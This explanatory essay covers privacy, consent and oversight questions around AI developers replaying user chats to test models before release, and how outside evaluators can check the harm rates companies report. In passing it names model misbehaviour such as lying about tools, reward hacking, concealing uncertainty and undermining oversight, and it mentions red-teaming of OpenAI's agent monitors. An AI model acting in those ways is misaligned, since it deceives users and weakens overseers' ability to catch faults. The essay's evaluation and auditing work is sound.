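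A company can rely on legitimate interests only if it has a lawful interest, the use is necessary for that interest, and the person's own interests and rights don't outweigh it, with particular care for children. Safety testing easily meets the first condition. The second depends on whether less intrusive material would work, and the poor results from synthetic conversations support the company's case that it wouldn't. The third depends partly on what people reasonably expect. The European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion on AI models that mentioning a use in a privacy policy doesn't by itself show that people expect it. Users can also object to the use, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

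If the company wants to use the chats for a new purpose, it has to show that this purpose is compatible with the original one. It weighs how closely the two purposes are linked, the setting in which users shared the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for users and the safeguards. Testing a chatbot on its own users' chats would probably count as compatible for most conversations. Scientific research with proper safeguards is automatically compatible, and the GDPR's preamble defines such research broadly enough to include privately funded research and technological development. Whether a routine pre-release test counts as scientific research is debatable.

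Sensitive data is the biggest legal difficulty. The suicidal man's message concerns his health, and the company can't rely on legitimate interests alone to use data about health, sex life, religion or political opinions. It also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or research authorised by EU or national law. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's highest court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rule. A random sample of chats will certainly contain a sensitive item, so the stricter rule would cover the whole sample unless the company could separate the sensitive data from the rest.

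Courts haven't always applied this strictly to AI. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, accepting legitimate interests as the legal basis. Using private chats is harder to justify on that basis, because their writers didn't publish them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training and testing sets despite efforts to remove it.

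### Research or quality control

Hospitals have dealt with a similar question for decades. The US rules for federally funded research define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Such a project normally needs ethics review, and either consent or a formal waiver. A hospital that counts its own infections to reduce them is doing quality improvement rather than research, and can use its patients' records without asking them.

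The line between improving a service and doing research on the people it serves is hard to draw. Starting in 2003, intensive-care units in Michigan used a short checklist for inserting catheters and recorded their infection rates. Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. Johns Hopkins University, which led the project, had judged it exempt from full ethics review. The federal research-protection office disagreed in 2007, and doctors protested that the ruling would lead to deaths. In 2008, the office said that hospitals could keep using the checklist and that such a project would probably have qualified for a waiver of consent.

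Deployment simulation has features of both product testing and research. A company that replays old chats to decide whether to release a model is checking its own product. But Williams and colleagues also registered hypotheses and published their results for other developers to learn from, which looks like research. The US rules generally don't bind a private company spending its own money, and they exempt much work on de-identified records. The distinction is also a weak ethical guide, because it depends on what the company intends to do with the results, which makes little difference to the person whose words it used.

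An ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study could not feasibly be done otherwise, and the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform people afterwards. Random-sample testing arguably meets the first two conditions. Informing people afterwards would be easy, since a company could show every user a notice of how many conversations it had tested and why. None of the three companies appears to do this.

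### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The best-known dispute over consent in product testing began in June 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had hidden either some positive posts or some negative posts from the feeds of 689,003 people. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

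None of these people knew about the experiment. The researchers wrote that everyone had accepted Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". Forbes then found that Facebook had added "research" to the relevant part of that policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. In an expression of concern, the journal noted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the federal rules, but that the study may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

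Facebook's defenders included the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, who pointed out that the company's software was already choosing what everyone saw, with unknown effects on their moods, and that the experiment was a way to learn what those effects were. Meyer and colleagues later ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants and found that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. Similarly, people who would be upset to learn that a company had replayed their chats in a safety test may not mind that it releases models without running that test.

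The comparison with Facebook is partly unfair to deployment simulation, because Facebook changed what people saw and might have made some of them sadder, while in a replay the candidate's reply never reaches the user. Facebook's experiment was more like a live trial, such as OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o update on some of its users, who got a different chatbot and might have acted on its advice. A developer needs a stronger justification for live trials than for replays, even though a trial may give better data. The researchers' claim about informed consent is still relevant to both, because people learn almost nothing about what they are agreeing to from a general clause about improving services.

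### Other ways to ask

Developers could recruit a panel of volunteers who agree to have their chats used in tests. Anthropic already does something similar for its interview studies, where people choose to take part. The consent is much better, and developers can explain the risks and contact people again. But volunteers differ from other users, and they may keep their worst moments out of chats they know a company is collecting.

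Paying people would bring in some who wouldn't volunteer, and a large company could afford it. If each contributor sends 50 messages a week for $10, a million messages cost $200,000. But payment doesn't stop people from holding back, and some may send pointless messages to earn the money. Volunteer and paid panels could both supply the conversations that people read closely or that a developer keeps for years, but ordinary traffic would still be needed.

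The simplest improvement would be a separate switch for safety testing, so that users could refuse to let their conversations train a commercial product but still help test its safety. If 20% of users refuse training and half of them would accept testing, the share missing from the sample falls from 20% to 10%. The switch could also make the sample worse if people who had never thought about testing turned it off. Leaving testing on by default is reasonable for ordinary conversations if the notice is prominent, but for sensitive data in Europe the company would still need explicit consent or another exception.

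An oversight board could decide on the remaining uses that nobody can sensibly ask users about, such as replaying the suicidal man's message. In England and Wales, an independent group with lay members advises on requests to use confidential patient records without consent, and considers whether the applicants could have asked patients or used anonymous data instead. A similar board for chatbots could approve particular tests, set a date for deleting each hard-case set, and forbid using the same conversations to increase engagement. Facebook set up an internal review panel for research after the 2014 dispute, but a company that appoints its own reviewers can also overrule them. To give users more protection than the company's own promise, a board would need members the company can't dismiss and the power to stop a test.

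## What outside evaluators can do without the private logs

An independent board could judge whether a test treats users fairly, but the public would still have to trust the developer's results. The developer decides which conversations are eligible, writes the grader's instructions, runs the test and chooses what to publish. It also has a reason to want the test to show a low rate of harm, since a bad result could delay a release. Outside researchers can test the model on conversations that people have agreed to make public, or persuade the company to let them study its private ones.

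### Conversations that anyone can download

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the website Hugging Face if they explicitly agreed to have their chats collected and published with identifying details removed. The requests are real, but they come from people who knew that strangers might read them. Many of the conversations are also very short. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, drew a random sample in which about 67% of conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting.

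LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size and comes from the group that started Chatbot Arena. Between April and August 2023, the group recorded conversations with 25 models on the Arena and on a demonstration site for its own model, Vicuna. Visitors first accepted terms that allowed publication. Many came to test or compare models, so the dataset probably contains more riddles and trick questions than ordinary use does.

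The open edition of a 2025 version of WildChat has about 3.2 million conversations. It excludes conversations that automatic filters flagged as toxic, which makes it safer to share but removes many of the requests a safety evaluator most needs.

Agent tasks are harder to publish because the files an agent opens may contain a company's code or passwords. Some programmers have put their coding sessions online, and researchers have run audits that continue from these sessions. The sessions probably come mostly from people whose work isn't confidential.

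### WildChat compared with live ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI can test how well a public collection stands in for private traffic because it knows the private rates. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last reply to 100,000 random WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of harm with those in live ChatGPT traffic. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for re-runs of recent private conversations. If the live rate is 20 per 100,000, an error of 2.44 means an estimate of about 8 or 49, and an error of 1.75 means about 11 or 35. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

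Sheahan and Carroll describe the same work on OpenAI's alignment research blog, with slightly different figures because they added two models, o3 and GPT-5. They found that 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the live rate, so an estimate of 10 per 100,000 is compatible with a live rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Such estimates can separate common failures from very rare ones, but an evaluator using them could easily miss the rate doubling or tripling between releases.

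The estimates and the live rates correlated at 0.65, though some of that comes from failures that are common in every model. Sheahan and Carroll therefore also ranked the five models within each category, once by WildChat rate and once by live rate. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, so the old conversations reveal some real differences between models. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on these conversations at a rate similar to its live rate, although people had written them more than a year before the model existed.

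WildChat did much worse on six kinds of failure that OpenAI associates with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to carry on a task in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other categories, which is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories. A multiplicative error can't be less than 1, so if six of the eight had errors of 37 or more, the average would be at least 28. Sheahan and Carroll call the 37-fold figure "raw", so it may lack the adjustment that stops near-zero rates from producing enormous ratios. The six categories also did significantly worse on a likelihood score, so WildChat does seem weaker on them, though how much weaker is unclear.

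This comparison used ChatGPT conversations, few of which involve long tasks with tools. Nobody appears to have tested how well a public collection predicts the behaviour of coding agents in live use.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model was being honest. Without it, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper, a difference that could be due to chance, and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the blog post. But the error roughly tripled for replies that conceal the model's uncertainty, for which the best evidence is often in the reasoning.

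An outside evaluator would also reproduce ChatGPT less faithfully. Sheahan and Carroll generated replies with the same safety software as the live product. An outsider usually reaches the model through the API, without ChatGPT's system prompt, and only after the company grants access. WildChat may also predict OpenAI's rates better than other companies', because it consists of ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues urge other laboratories to run the same check on their own traffic. If WildChat became a standard dataset for audits, developers could overfit their models to it.

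### Ranking models from four laboratories

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four laboratories. Each model replied to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. The researchers gave the judge no list of harms, because companies disagree about what a model should refuse.

The resulting order closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models, which uses invented conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining human oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order. The Petri scores came from a published chart on which some points had no label. Sheahan and Carroll inferred those models' names from their release dates, so a few of the names could be wrong.

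Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two rankings, but don't know which is right. A model that behaves well in ordinary chats may also behave well under pressure, in which case a test on WildChat would be informative about serious risks. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as inventing facts or misjudging when to refuse, in which case neither ranking would be very informative about serious risks.

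The WildChat ranking, at least, must depend on common failures, because a failure that occurs in 20 of every 100,000 replies would turn up only about twice in 10,000, too seldom to affect a model's place much. Researchers could test the second explanation by ranking the models again on only Petri's most serious scenarios. The models' age might also explain part of the match. If newer models do better on almost any test, two unrelated tests could agree because both rank the models by release date.

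An OpenAI model used as the judge may prefer replies that follow OpenAI's own policies. The judge didn't know which model had written each reply, and replacing it with o3 reversed only 5 of the 105 pairs, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. The match with Petri, Anthropic's tool, is better evidence against a large bias, since Anthropic has no reason to build a tool that favors OpenAI. A smaller bias could still change the gaps between models without changing their order. Outsiders can check this because the prompts are public and companies sell access to the models. Repeating the test with another company's model as judge would take 150,000 replies.

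### Anthropic's pilot with three outside groups

Old public chats can't show what people ask for today. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, study its recent traffic through Anthropic Insights, which gives researchers only summaries and counts. Anthropic (2026) believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai, and METR studied sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. The samples included no business or API customers.

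The groups wrote the questions that Claude answered about each conversation. They couldn't refine them on the private data because every attempt would have needed another privacy review, so they refined them on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual than WildChat's. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

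Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that would help people break its rules, but it couldn't block a finding for being embarrassing. It redacted or removed groups covering 4.28% of conversations for Stanford, 3.85% for Oxford (not counting the withheld question) and 2.96% for METR, and it told the researchers why. The redacted and removed material includes descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards, which a safety evaluator would especially want to see.

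The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. In the Oxford group's early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time, but this relies on Claude's guesses of how long each task would have taken without AI. None of the three groups estimated how often Claude does harm.

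The summaries would be a poor way to estimate how common a problem is. Anthropic warns that they can overstate safety problems, for example by describing legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A group's title tends to reflect its most worrying conversations. Anthropic's published accuracy figures cover only the topics of conversations, not judgements about Claude's behaviour, and two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic recommends having Claude sort conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is.

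Anthropic published the exact summaries that the researchers received, so anyone can check whether the conclusions follow from them. But nobody outside the company can compare the summaries with the conversations, which even the researchers never saw.

### Which claims an outsider could verify

Some other routes bring outsiders closer to the company's own figures. The table sets them beside the two already described.

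| Route | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running public conversations | How an available model replies to them | That they resemble current use |
| Reading published summaries | Whether the conclusions follow from the summaries | That the summaries match the conversations |
| Auditors inside the company | The auditors' reasoning, where they can publish the evidence | Their judgement of the rest |
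| An outsider's grader on the company's servers | The definition of harm, and how the grader does on public examples | That the company drew the sample fairly |
| Forecasts published before release | What the company predicted, when, and how it scored itself | The live rates |

Auditors have gained much more access in the past year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A METR team began receiving access similar to an employee's in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

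Auditors with inside access can test the tools a company uses to measure misbehaviour. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI relies on monitors of this kind to count misbehaviour when it replays coding tasks.

Auditors can also disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

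Readers can't always see the evidence behind such a judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the auditors had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. METR (2025) had judged the redactions in another Anthropic report justified on balance, but readers could not check this themselves.

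Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view and tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

Auditors of traffic-derived tests could publish a lot without revealing much to competitors. They could report how many conversations each eligibility rule removed, which OpenAI hasn't done. They could also regrade the flagged replies. GPT-5.4's live harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000 is about 444 flagged replies in 700,000, which one person could read in a few days. Regrading would reveal the grader's false positives but not the harmful replies it missed, and it would let another stranger read private conversations.

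An evaluator who never sees a conversation could write the grader's instructions and have the company run them on its logs, returning only the totals. To check this set-up, the evaluator could run the grader on the public WildChat dataset and ask the company to do the same on its own servers. Matching results would show that the company can run the grader correctly, but not that it drew a random sample of its private traffic. Planting conversations with known faults wouldn't help much, because a sample of 250,000 conversations out of 500 million would include only one in every 2,000 planted conversations.

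Forecasts leave a dated public record, so anyone can compare OpenAI's first registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the revised ones. Williams and colleagues also published the forecast, the previous model's rate and the live rate for every category, so readers can recalculate the scores. This makes it hard for a company to hide a bad forecast, or to claim after a release that it had expected a problem.

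Outside evaluators still have to get the live rates from the company. A reader of the registration probably couldn't have spotted the copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, because the correct count was in private data. The researchers' own disclosure of the error, which had favoured their method, is some evidence of good faith.

Outside evaluators can use WildChat to roughly check the rates a company reports for its live traffic. If a company reported 2 cases per 100,000 and a re-run of WildChat gave 100 per 100,000, the gap would be far outside the range that covered 95% of OpenAI's results, and the company would need to explain it. But a company that reported half its true rate would easily pass this check, and catching it would require someone independent to grade a random sample of the live traffic.
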